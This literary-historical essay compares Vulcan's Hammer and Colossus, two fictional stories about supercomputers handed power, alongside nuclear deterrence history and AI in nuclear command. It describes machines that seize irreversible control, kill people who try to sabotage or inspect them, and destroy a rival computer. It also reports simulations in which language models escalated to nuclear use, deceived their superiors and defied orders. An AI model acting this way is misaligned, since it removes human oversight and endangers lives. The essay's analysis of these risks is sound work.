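# Cold War fiction of supercomputers handed world government

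## The two stories and the world they were written in

*Vulcan's Hammer*, by the American writer Philip K. Dick, and *Colossus*, by the British writer D. F. Jones, are Cold War science fiction stories in which people put a computer in charge of keeping the peace because they no longer trust one another to do it. The computer proves more capable than its makers supposed. It treats interference as a threat, kills people who interfere, and ends up ruling the people it was meant to protect. Dick published *Vulcan's Hammer* as a magazine story in 1956 and as a novel in 1960. Jones's novel appeared in 1966, and Joseph Sargent directed the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in 1970.

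Writers on artificial intelligence now cite these plots as early pictures of a danger they take seriously, and two terms help in comparing the fiction with that danger. A machine's *mandate* is the standing task that people give it when they hand it power, such as preventing war. An *AI takeover* happens when an AI system gains control over human affairs and people cannot undo it. By this definition, Colossus has achieved a takeover by the end of both Jones's novel and the film. Vulcan 3, the computer in Dick's 1960 novel, comes close but fails because rebels destroy it.

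### Publication and authors

The Scott Meredith Literary Agency, which represented Dick, received the story on 16 April of 1953 or 1954; the records differ on the year. The case for 1953 is largely a matter of taste. If Dick wrote the story in 1954, it came straight after *Solar Lottery*, a much better work, and at a time when most of his other stories dealt with psychic powers. That evidence is weak, but the plot does not depend on which year is correct. The story ran to about 22,800 words, and *Future Science Fiction* printed it in issue 29 in 1956.

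Early in January 1960 Donald Wollheim, an editor at Ace Books, proposed that Dick expand the story to a novel of 40,000 words. On 4 January Dick wrote to Meredith that the printed version was "a botched job" and that he had botched it himself. He thought the ending was terrible and the good ideas were in roughly the first third. He also called parts of the story superb, and he wanted to build those up and cut back the rest.

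Most of the letter is about money. No magazine would buy an expanded version of a story already in print, so Ace would be the only customer, and Dick would be working for months without an advance. Wollheim had recently come to dislike another of his expansions, the one that became *Dr. Futurity*. Dick also had a contract for a mainstream novel, which he regarded as his real work; he wrote science fiction for the income. But Ace had asked for the book, and Dick believed that the opening deserved a better story than the one he had given it. He asked Ace for a firmer commitment, added that he would enjoy the job, and wrote the book in March and April. Ace published it that September at 35 cents as half of an Ace Double, a paperback containing two short novels. The other was John Brunner's *The Skynappers*.

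Hachette's *D. F. Jones*, a publisher's biography, describes Jones as a naval commander during the Second World War, but SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F* reports the rank only as a claim. The two sources also disagree on whether he was born in 1917 or 1918. He held a decoration for officers of the Royal Naval Volunteer Reserve, so he almost certainly served in the navy, whatever his wartime rank. *Colossus* was his first novel. Its two sequels, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), introduce a religion that worships the computer and, later, Martians. In SF Encyclopedia's view, they dilute the original's warning. British codebreakers used machines named Colossus during the war, but the government kept them secret until the 1970s, so the shared name may be a coincidence.

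Universal Pictures released the film in New York in the spring of 1970 as *The Forbin Project*, withdrew it after poor ticket sales, and re-released it that August under its present title. James Bridges wrote the screenplay. Control Data Corporation, a computer manufacturer, is said to have lent $4.8 million worth of working equipment for the set in return for publicity, so the machines on screen are largely real equipment of the period.

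### The plots

Dick's novel is set in 2029. A single world government, Unity, has run the planet since the third world war, and its directors govern through the computer Vulcan 3. A rebel movement, the Healers, opposes them. Jason Dill, Unity's managing director, keeps all news of the Healers from Vulcan 3 on the advice of the older computer, Vulcan 2, which fears that its successor would order a mass execution. Vulcan 2 has also secretly started the Healers movement. Vulcan 3 notices the gap in its data and builds hammers, mobile machines that first gather information and later kill. At a meeting in Geneva, Dill is charged with treason for withholding the data, and he dies in the fighting that breaks out. The directors split, and one of them, William Barris, joins the Healers' leader, Father Fields, in an attack that destroys Vulcan 3 and ends Unity's rule. The 1956 magazine story has the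 same broad plot, in which Vulcan 3 governs and people struggle to take government back.

Jones's novel takes place in the 1990s. Professor Charles Forbin has built Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, and the President of the United States of North America gives it irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons. Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a link. The two computers soon exchange science that no human knows, and the alarmed governments cut the line. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored. The leaders give in, though the intercepted missiles still kill thousands. Forbin's colleagues try to disable warheads during routine maintenance, passing messages under cover of Forbin's pretended affair with the scientist Cleo Markham. Colossus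 detects the sabotage, detonates the warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. By then it has announced that it controls the world, and it tells Forbin that people will come to love it.

Sargent's film keeps this sequence but changes many details. When the governments cut the link, Colossus stops the Soviet missile in time, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town, and both governments put out cover stories. Forbin's team plan to replace the warheads' triggers with fakes, and some of his programmers try to overload Colossus with an altered test program, so Colossus has them shot. It merges with Guardian, acquires a synthetic voice and presents itself to a worldwide audience as "the voice of World Control". Then it detonates two missiles, one in each country, as a lesson to the saboteurs. Its plans for a larger computer require removing 500,000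 people from Crete; in the novel, the site is the Isle of Wight. Forbin's last word in the film is a defiant "Never!", to which Jones's novel adds a final "Never?"

### Nuclear weapons and military computers

Nuclear weapons are behind both plots, but the two stories reflect different stages of the arms race. When Dick's agent received his story, the American stockpile held fewer than two thousand warheads, and a nuclear attack on the United States would have come by bomber and taken hours to arrive. In the novel, a third world war has already happened and its survivors have set up a government to prevent another, and the plot depends little on how quickly a machine can react.

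By 1966 the United States owned more than thirty thousand warheads. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and such a missile needed about half an hour to travel between the two countries. The American radar at Thule in Greenland, built to detect missiles coming over the pole, could give about fifteen minutes' warning. In that time somebody had to decide whether the warning was genuine, wake the president and get an order out. Much could depend on human judgement at that point. On 5 October 1960 the Thule radar reported a large missile attack, but it had picked up the rising moon. Officers at the North American air defence command doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. Jones's President wants to relieve people of such decisions, but doing so also removes the chance for officers to doubt a false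 warning.

Some of the technology for such a step already existed. In the 1950s the United States Air Force worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and IBM to develop an air defence system called SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to a direction centre, a windowless concrete building that housed two identical computers, one working and one in reserve, each with tens of thousands of vacuum tubes. The working computer combined the readings into a single picture of the aircraft overhead and displayed it on screens. An operator pointed a light-sensitive "gun" at a blip to get information about it or to label it hostile. The computer then calculated a course for an interceptor, and it could send steering commands directly to some aircraft and missiles. The first centre went into service in 1958, and more than twenty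 were running by the early 1960s.

SAGE was only semi-automatic, since people identified the aircraft on screens and gave the order to attack. It was also designed for bombers, and missiles had made it partly obsolete before the Air Force finished building it. Jones imagined Colossus as a similar system built for missiles, with no operators and with the firing decision made by the machine. He had only to extend a real design, which may be why the premise has aged better than the sequels.

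SAGE cannot have been a model for Dick's magazine story, because the first direction centre opened four or five years after his agent received it. The public idea of a computer at that time came from other events, such as the election night of November 1952. The UNIVAC computer correctly forecast a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower from a small share of the returns, but the television network CBS held the forecast back because it contradicted the polls. By the time Dick wrote, people were therefore familiar with the idea of a machine that could predict people's behaviour better than the experts could.

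### World government

Unity looks odd to a reader today because few people now expect a world government. In the years just after 1945, many serious people campaigned for one. Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born writer and publisher, wrote the campaign's best-known book, *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945). He argued that wars happen when groups with full sovereignty come into contact, whether tribes, cities or nations, and that wars between them stop when they transfer that sovereignty to a larger unit. He concluded that treaties and leagues of sovereign states would fail, and that only a law above the nations could keep the peace.

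Albert Einstein recommended the book and took up the cause. In an interview that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and commit their military strength to it, and that the United States entrust it with the secret of the bomb. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. The governments in Dick's and Jones's fiction make much the same bargain, except that they give the power to a machine, and the tyranny Einstein feared comes about.

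One version of the idea reached official diplomacy. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Any state that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

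The quarrel was about who would have to trust whom, and for how long. Each side could see that the other might cheat in the interim, and neither would accept an authority that the other might come to dominate. An impartial computer is one fictional way around this, and Vulcan 3 plays roughly that role for Unity. Jones instead has each superpower build its own machine, and the machines form the union that the diplomats could not. By the early 1950s, with a war on in Korea, the campaign for world government had lost most of its force, so Dick was using an idea that his readers would remember but no longer expect to see realised.

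### The governing machine

Before Dick wrote his story, a French friar had linked the idea of a world state to the computer. In October 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Dominique Dubarle reviewed it in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December. Dubarle was a Dominican and a philosopher, and Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* notes his training in mathematical logic. His review, reprinted in full in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), was headlined "Towards the governing machine".

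Dubarle began with existing or foreseeable machines that could aim guns by predicting an aircraft's path or play a fair game of chess. Machines could therefore predict events and choose the best move, at least within limits. He compared government to a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, with a great many players and rules that nobody has fully written down. A machine that gathered enough information about production, markets and average human psychology could make the state the best-informed player in every part of the game, and the only one coordinating all the parts. Everyone else would then have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperating with the plan. The state would not need to use violence, because playing the game well would be enough. Dubarle imagined this happening either among many states or under a single world government, which he thought would apparently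 be much simpler.

He did not expect it soon. There was too much information to collect, and the rules of the human game change as the players react to each result. His example was the previous month's American election, when the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted Harry Truman's defeat. He thought only two conditions could hold the game steady enough for a machine. The mass of players would have to be either unaware of what was going on, while a few skilled players exploited them, or willing to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders. In his view, either condition would lead to a political monster that made the all-powerful state of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* look like a pleasant joke.

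Dubarle himself soon backed away from the idea. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the review and its reception, reports that he told readers of the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for a scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it. Triclot also explains why a Frenchman might picture a computer as a government. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French effort to build a computer, modelled its design on the division of labour in a calculating office, which made it easy to imagine the whole administration as a machine. The Vulcan computers similarly take over the work of an office's staff, whereas Colossus descends from the gun-aiming device.

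Wiener quoted the review at length and answered it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). The English text he printed contains an error that hides part of Dubarle's point. The French refers to a single government of the planet, but the English has "a human government of this planet", which omits the idea of a world state until "a great World State" appears a page later.

In the revised edition, Wiener replied that the danger of the governing machine lay with people. He considered the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, since it had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose and could not cope with the range of chance in human affairs. But a person or group might use such machines to tighten control over everyone else, or political leaders might govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought something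 like this was already happening in Washington and Moscow, where planners were applying game theory to war and propaganda. A few pages later he also warned that a machine that could not learn would be literal-minded, and that one that could learn would be under no obligation to decide as people would.

On the evidence of 1954, Wiener was right about the hardware, and his answer fits Dick's novel rather well. Unity's directors rule through Vulcan 3, and for much of the book human officials fight over who will control the information that reaches it. Jones wrote about the possibility that Wiener had set aside, since Colossus needs no human master and the President does not want more control over anyone. Neither author had to read Dubarle or Wiener to arrive at his plot, because *Newsweek*, *Scientific American* and *Time* had all covered *Cybernetics* before the end of 1948, as Triclot records.

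## How the machine is given power that cannot be taken back

Colossus and Vulcan 3 are both appointed to power. A president signs the order that activates Colossus, and an international agreement gives the Vulcan computers supreme authority. Neither transfer has a working procedure for taking the power back, and in Jones's novel the people in charge see this as the scheme's main advantage.

### The President's order

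Jones opens his novel with the handover, in a chapter largely available as a sample on the bookselling site BingeBooks. Forbin arrives at the White House after twelve years' work and certifies that Colossus meets all its requirements. When the President notices that he does not seem pleased, Forbin admits to a feeling, "more by instinct than anything I can prove", that the machine has large side effects built into it. He compares it to the broad-band insecticides of his youth, which killed the red mite's insect predators and let the mite thrive. The Army had to burn thousands of acres with flame-throwers, and twenty years later there are still places where nobody can keep chickens. The President replies that the country beat the mite. Forbin agrees, but says people could withdraw the insecticide, whereas with Colossus "there is no way of walking back".

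The President has already thought about side effects enough to satisfy himself and expects to deal with them as they come up. He cites Harry Truman's desk sign, "The buck stops here", and says Colossus will now take the buck of "a mega-million lives" that every president since Roosevelt has carried. Forbin sees that the President's wish to be rid of this burden has blinded him to objections. The President also likes the power the project gives him and the country, is thinking of posterity, and expects the announcement to finish the Cold War if he stages it properly. He plans to get rid of Forbin by giving him a medal and a university presidency.

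The President then dictates a written order, as Commander-in-Chief, to activate Colossus at 0800 on the 5th, a little over two days away. Congress and the allies have no part in the scene, and the public learns of the activation afterwards. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the novel on its American publication, quotes the broadcast announcing that since eight o'clock that morning the defence of the nation, and of the free world with it, "has been the responsibility of a machine". One of Forbin's colleagues thinks scientists should be banned from reading *Frankenstein*, as Dellinger (2019) recounts in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, and Forbin answers that everyone else should be required to read it.

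Forbin's certificate is weaker than it sounds because Colossus made the final check itself. Someone suggested this when Forbin's staff could find no more faults. A group at Yale studied the idea for a week and concluded that the computer would do the job better than people could, and a group in Boston confirmed this. Colossus then examined itself for three days and nights and reported that it was satisfied about an hour before the meeting. Forbin tells the President this and says that it almost scares him, but the President takes it as good news about the quality of the product.

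Sargent's film drops the private interview and puts Forbin on a platform beside the President, where Forbin sounds much more confident. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's *colossus forbin project 1970* (2020) transcribes much of the scene, and the President's speech is the fullest account of the mandate. He says Colossus studies the intelligence that people feed it and decides, from that alone, whether somebody is about to attack. If so, it immediately chooses and delivers "whatever it considers appropriate". Its decisions are better than human ones because it can absorb more knowledge than any genius and "knows no fear, no hate, no envy". It cannot lose its temper, and it "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat".

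The President presents that last clause as a safeguard, but Colossus also judges what counts as a threat. The announced terms also give Colossus a good deal more than a second strike, because a machine that acts when an attack is imminent will sometimes have to fire first.

### How Colossus is locked in

In the film, Forbin starts Colossus with a small remote control. It sits inside a mountain with its own nuclear reactor and a moat of radiation to keep people out. It receives data from more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices. Forbin tells his audience that it is "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated" and that no human being can touch it. Because it can defend itself, the government no longer needs to keep it secret. Soon afterwards, his staff report that an infra-red satellite lost power and that Colossus switched to a backup without losing any data. They are pleased,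 and some wonder what is left for them to do.

In the film, Colossus has no off switch because it came out of a military programme whose designers wanted to keep out human intervention, presumably Soviet. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a joking guide for would-be builders of wicked computers, contrasts it with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which came out of a space programme and has higher functions that an astronaut can shut down. A Soviet agent might also reach any switch that Forbin could. In Jones's novel, Jack Fisher, one of Forbin's senior mathematicians, turns out to be a Soviet spy. Many viewers nonetheless see the missing switch as the weak point of the story. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a designer's analysis of the film, finds nearly everything in it believable except that engineers would make the machine impossible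 to unplug.

The designers remove the machine's controls so that an enemy can't use them, but this also prevents the owners from controlling the machine.

### The Lisbon Laws

In Dick's 1960 novel *Vulcan's Hammer*, the handover takes place before the story begins. The World Dick Made's short guide of the same name dates the end of the Atomic War to 1992 and the Lisbon Laws to 1993. Under these laws, the nations of the world gave absolute power to the supercomputers, which they considered objective and impartial. Jason Dill says the nations agreed to subordinate themselves to "a common supranational authority, for the good of all mankind", and to do so "in a realistic manner" rather than in "the idealistic manner of the UN days".

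The argument for the handover depends on Dill's appeal to realism. In Dick's future, a nuclear war has proved Emery Reves right that treaties between sovereign states cannot keep the peace. People would still have quarreled over who dominated a world government of human beings, but nobody could suspect a computer of favoring its own country. A devastating war also leaves survivors willing to sign agreements they would have refused a few years earlier, and those agreements bind people who never signed them. By 2029, when the novel takes place, nobody under fifty can have had a say. Marion Fields, the nine-year-old daughter of the rebel leader, tells her class that the Lisbon Laws dethroned God.

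The laws explain why people obey Vulcan 3, while restricted access determines who can influence it. Dill is the only person allowed to communicate with the computer. A reader's review, *Vulcan's Hammer* (charlesdee, 2013), describes its location as an "impregnable stronghold deep underground in Switzerland". Dill supplies much of what the computer knows and brings back its answers, but even he has little time to study them. *AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick's Vulcan's Hammer* (He, 2025) quotes the novel's description of the output as a ribbon of letters that "appeared briefly and then vanished". Colossus, by contrast, types on paper, so its operators have a record to argue over.

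This arrangement keeps other people from tampering with Vulcan 3, but it also gives Dill great power, because the other directors have to take his word for what he has told the computer and what it has said. However good its logic, Vulcan 3 is less impartial when all its information comes from Dill. Dick's plot begins with Dill's silence about the Healers, and Vulcan 3 eventually gets around its reliance on him.

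### Which lock is stronger

People can in principle repeal a law, so the legal protection Dick gives Vulcan 3 looks weaker than a mountain, but it holds quite well against anyone inside the system. The nations that accepted the Lisbon Laws have given way to Unity's eleven divisions, whose directors owe their positions to the arrangement they would have to undo. The law leaves so little room that Dill is charged with treason for withholding data from Vulcan 3, the one restraint any human still has on it. Barris finds no official way to remove the computer and eventually uses a bomb.

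The bomb works on Vulcan 3, but nothing comparable works on Colossus. In the film and Jones's first novel, nobody gets near Colossus after its activation, because the mountain keeps everyone out. The Lisbon Laws bind officials but cannot stop someone who has decided to break them. The publisher's copy on the 1976 Arrow paperback of *Vulcan's Hammer* calls Vulcan 3 "autonomous, self-servicing", which suggests that it could do without its engineers, but it still needed a building, which people could enter.

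Nobody in either story can reliably inspect the machine. Colossus ran its own final test. The best inspector in Dick's novel is Vulcan 2, which concluded, in a report that He quotes, that its successor, Vulcan 3, manipulated "nonrational values of an ultimate kind" and was "in essence alive". It also deduced that Vulcan 3 would develop something close to a living thing's drive to survive. The warning was accurate and came in time, but it reached one official, who had no lawful way to act on it under the Lisbon Laws. Vulcan 3 ended further inspection by destroying Vulcan 2.

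Colossus is less self-sufficient than the President's speech suggests. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, it can launch the missiles but needs people to change their targets. Crews still service the warheads, the programming office can still type instructions, and the government owns the communication lines. When Colossus first asks for a link to Guardian in the film, Forbin's team refuse and tell it not to repeat the request. Half an hour passes, nothing happens, and they conclude that they are still in charge. Formally, the President has given up only the defence of the country. He and his staff lose the rest of their power when they cut the link between the two computers and Colossus responds by launching a missile, because any further refusal could lead to the destruction of a city. Later attempts to disarm it fail.

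The President loses control on two dates. He knows the first, when the machine is activated, and marks it with a ceremony. The second comes when he can no longer refuse the machine anything, and he learns of it only after it has passed.

### The case for handing over

The reasons for a handover were respectable in 1966, and some still are, although Jones somewhat encourages readers to see the President as a fool.

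One reason is that small risks add up. In the novel's broadcast, in a passage that the blog Probe/Search reproduces, the President quotes Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, as saying that a man may walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but nobody should expect him to do it for two hundred years. If human governments run a 1 per cent chance each year of blundering into nuclear war, the chance that they do so is about 10 per cent within ten years and about 87 per cent within two hundred. If the risk never falls, somebody who wants the species to last ought to accept a machine with a fairly high chance of being faulty, provided that the fault is the only danger it brings.

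Speed is another reason to hand control to a computer. A missile's half-hour flight leaves a president a few minutes to decide, in fear, on evidence he cannot check. A computer can use all of the available time. Handing over control also makes the president less worth killing. In the novel, Forbin passes through gates, searches and guards on his way in and thinks that practically all of this security will be unnecessary from now on. He does not say why, but an enemy gains little by killing a man who no longer commands the missiles.

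Only the argument about credibility requires the handover to be irrevocable. The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory behind it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government may threaten to destroy any country that attacks it, but once its own cities are gone, retaliation will not bring them back. The government might then decide to do nothing, and an attacker who foresees this has no reason to believe the threat. Schelling's solution was that people can gain power over an opponent by giving up their own freedom of choice. If a general burns the bridge behind his army, an enemy who sees this knows that the army cannot retreat and will fight.

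An attack is not worth making if the loss from retaliation, multiplied by the probability that retaliation comes, is greater than the gain. A human president may hesitate, die or surrender, all of which lower that probability, so giving the decision to a sealed machine raises it almost to one. A switch in the President's hands would weaken the deterrent, because an enemy could hope to frighten, bribe or persuade him into using it. A commitment also deters only if the enemy knows about it, and the President tells the world about the machine, with diagrams and photographs.

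Dick's nations would each accept a common authority if the others did, but none will disarm if its neighbours can later withdraw. An agreement that anyone can leave may collapse at the first serious quarrel, so the laws give the authority absolute power.

### The Doomsday Machine and the case against

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, took this logic to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), published the same year as Schelling's book. He asked readers to imagine a device, costing perhaps ten billion dollars, that could destroy all human life. It would be buried deep underground and connected to a computer that received reports from hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn called it a Doomsday Machine,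 and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the name famous.

Kahn proposed the Doomsday Machine in order to reject it. He wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine meets most of these criteria very well, but it cannot be controlled. If it fails once, whether through a mistake or because an enemy does not believe in it, it kills everybody, and nobody can intervene to make an exception. Kahn thought this ruled it out, and he observed that nearly everyone else agreed, apart from some scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible.

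Like Kahn's Doomsday Machine, Colossus has sensors, an underground computer and an automatic response, but it also has discretion, which weakens the case for building it. In Schelling's theory, a commitment should be predictable to the opponent. The Doomsday Machine goes off after five explosions but not after four, so an enemy knows exactly what to avoid. Colossus weighs evidence and decides for itself what is appropriate, so a country that builds it has committed itself to accepting the machine's judgement rather than to a particular response. The President should ask for a simple tripwire if he wants credibility, and a wish for good judgement gives him no reason to make the machine irremovable.

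The President also gains little deterrence by making retaliation nearly certain. In the inequality above, *L* is enormous. If the attacker stands to lose a hundred times what it hopes to gain, even a two per cent chance of retaliation will deter it, so raising *r* from one half to nearly one adds little. Schelling argued that a threat can work when it leaves something to chance, and the American stockpile of 1966 was easily large enough for that. But the machine adds the danger of acting on a false alarm, because nobody can stop it. The President's statement that Colossus cannot act without a threat amounts to a claim that this danger is zero.

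Russell's tightrope has a similar weakness. It assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for two centuries, but governments can reduce it. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and arms treaties followed. Sci-fi Interfaces remarks that people came back from the brink of 1968 without a machine dictator, through diplomacy, public pressure and Stanislav Petrov. Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. He judged the report false, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov was also lucky, and his case is evidence both that a person can correct a machine and that the world came close to nuclear war.

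Forbin's insecticide remains the best objection, in my view of the argument's structure, because it concerns a kind of error and not its probability.

People discover most side effects by using a thing, and they survive them by stopping. The President has paid for a device that he cannot stop. The Soviet leaders announce their own machine, Guardian, almost at once, and when both governments have made commitments they cannot reverse, neither can give way. Schelling had noticed the same danger in commitments.

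### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built something close to Kahn's machine, as the American journalist David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could give an order. Their engineers considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate without anyone alive to command it, but the leadership rejected it. The Soviets instead built Perimeter, which keeps people in the launch chain. It was tested successfully in November 1984 and went on duty early in 1985.

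Perimeter is normally dormant. In a crisis the leadership or the general staff switches it on, which gives a small crew in a deep bunker advance, conditional permission to launch. If instruments detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the crew have lost contact with the leadership, they can launch command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. Some of the men who worked on Perimeter thought it gave leaders more time, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was false. This uses Schelling's argument to support delay, which is a much better use of it than the President's.

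The Soviet government kept its "Dead Hand" system secret, which wasted most of its value as a deterrent. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it in the *New York Times* in 1993, and a Russian missile commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to it during an exchange of threats with Donald Trump. Outsiders do not know how much of it works today or how automatic it is.

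In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" on *War on the Rocks*. They repeated the argument from speed, saying that hypersonic and cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact until a president could no longer respond. They proposed considering an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, decide how to respond from options chosen beforehand, and direct the forces. The following month Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, said that he was as enthusiastic as anyone about the technology but would make an exception for nuclear command and control.

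### What governments have promised

Official policy has followed Shanahan. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American defence act passed that December made it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

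The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision, while the posture review also covers the information on which a president decides. A president who gives the order himself, relying on a warning that only a computer has assessed, satisfies the Biden–Xi statement. He is also in something like the position of Dick's Unity directors, who accept what comes up from the computer in the basement.

Governments can also withdraw these promises. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating artificial intelligence into nuclear command systems, which called for human control and oversight. The United States and Russia voted against it, although neither says it wants a machine that launches missiles by itself.

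### An unemotional machine in a simulated crisis

The President's best-known reason for trusting Colossus is that it has no emotions, so it will not start a war in anger. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, allow a rough test of whether an emotionless decision-maker is safer.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran nuclear war games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, on a ladder adapted from Kahn's work.

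At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Payne also found that conflicts sped up when both sides had a reputation for carrying out their threats, which makes it harder to argue that two perfectly credible machines would keep the peace.

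For *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), Xu, Li, Chen and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models acting as autonomous agents under pressure. Some agents took a catastrophic step, such as a nuclear strike, that nobody had told them to take, and some of those went on to deceive their superiors about it or to act against direct orders. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous.

None of this shows what a purpose-built warning computer would do. Language models learn from human writing, including many thrillers and a fair amount of Kahn's work, and nobody dies in a simulation. Only models played in Payne's games, so there are no human results to compare with theirs. The nearest comparison is a 2018 article by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who studied the records of American war games and found that the participating officials and officers were mostly reluctant to use nuclear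 weapons. Fear and disgust, whose absence the President counts as an advantage, may have been part of the reason.

Payne's finding about deadlines bears most directly on Colossus. In games without a fixed end, GPT-5.2 was cautious and tended to lose, but with a deadline it became much more willing to escalate. The case for replacing the President rests on how short the half-hour is, yet the calmest player in these games also became dangerous when time was short.

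## How the machine learns more than its makers expected

Colossus receives almost everything the American government knows about its enemies, yet it detects Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, before American intelligence does. Vulcan 3 receives only what one official chooses to tell it, but it infers the existence of the Healers from gaps in its data. These discoveries lead to most of the later trouble in both plots.

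### Colossus finds Guardian

At the press conference in Sargent's film, Forbin says people often ask him whether Colossus can think creatively or start a new line of thought, and he answers that it cannot. Fehlinger (2001), in *Colossus and the Singularity*, transcribes this and much of the dialogue that follows. He was writing to a mailing list whose members discussed the Singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving machines advance beyond human understanding, and he thought the film had described it decades earlier.

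Soon after Forbin's answer, Colossus displays the message "There is another system". The President checks with the Soviet ambassador and learns that Guardian exists and is about to start work. Grauber, the director of the CIA, says his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but did not know what it was. Colossus may therefore have reached its conclusion from evidence the analysts also had, although the film never explains how.

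Everyone present has an explanation for the tip that leaves the project looking sound. Forbin suspects a malfunction or a prank by his programmers. The President suspects a spy among them, a reasonable guess, since Jones's novel puts one on the staff. The Defense Secretary calls the tip an unexpected bonus. Forbin had not expected it either, and he says that if his team finds no bugs, Colossus is "built even better than we thought".

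Forbin counts it as a fault when the machine falls short of its specification, but not when it exceeds it. Back in California he runs a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds, and Colossus finishes it in 6.45 seconds, about 170 times as fast. He tells the President that computing power has risen about 200-fold and that everything else works as expected, except for the "heuristic programming section". The President asks what that is, and the men around the table laugh. Forbin explains that it simulates human learning, and says his team has no complaints so long as it is "directed solely to the execution of its problems".

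Fehlinger finds this report so bland that it comes close to lying to the President, unless Forbin is deceiving himself. A milder explanation is that Colossus meets the condition Forbin states. Its problem is to defend the country against a Soviet attack, and Guardian, a Soviet computer that controls missiles, matters more to that problem than almost anything else. Learning about Guardian is an *instrumental subgoal*, something pursued because it helps with another goal. A machine that has to predict what an enemy will do could have the same reason to learn nearly anything, so Forbin's condition excludes very little.

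HiLobrow's *KLAATU YOU (41)* (2020), an essay on the film, notes the same habit in the rest of the staff. Their remarks are true but give no one a reason to stop. When Colossus learns at an unfathomable pace, they say it is exceeding expectations, and when it finds a rival in the Soviet Union, they say the history of science is full of simultaneous discoveries.

### The link

Colossus next demands a communication line to Guardian. The film's programmers at first ignore the demand, accusing one another of playing a joke. In Jones's novel the demand is a request, which worries Forbin because, according to Hachette Australia's description of the book, the computer he built should not be able to ask at all. He agrees to the link anyway because he thinks finding out about Guardian fits the mission of defending the country. Guardian asks its makers for the same thing, and both governments consent.

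In the film, Forbin persuades the President by arguing that the Americans will learn a great deal about the Soviet system if they set up "exactly what Colossus wants". When the President asks what he means by "wants", Forbin replies that Colossus has discovered another system, has realised that its own makers don't know about that system, and now wants to know more. His answer attributes curiosity and initiative to Colossus, though he has publicly said it has neither. The President agrees for the sake of the intelligence and seems to give little thought to what the Soviet machine might learn in return.

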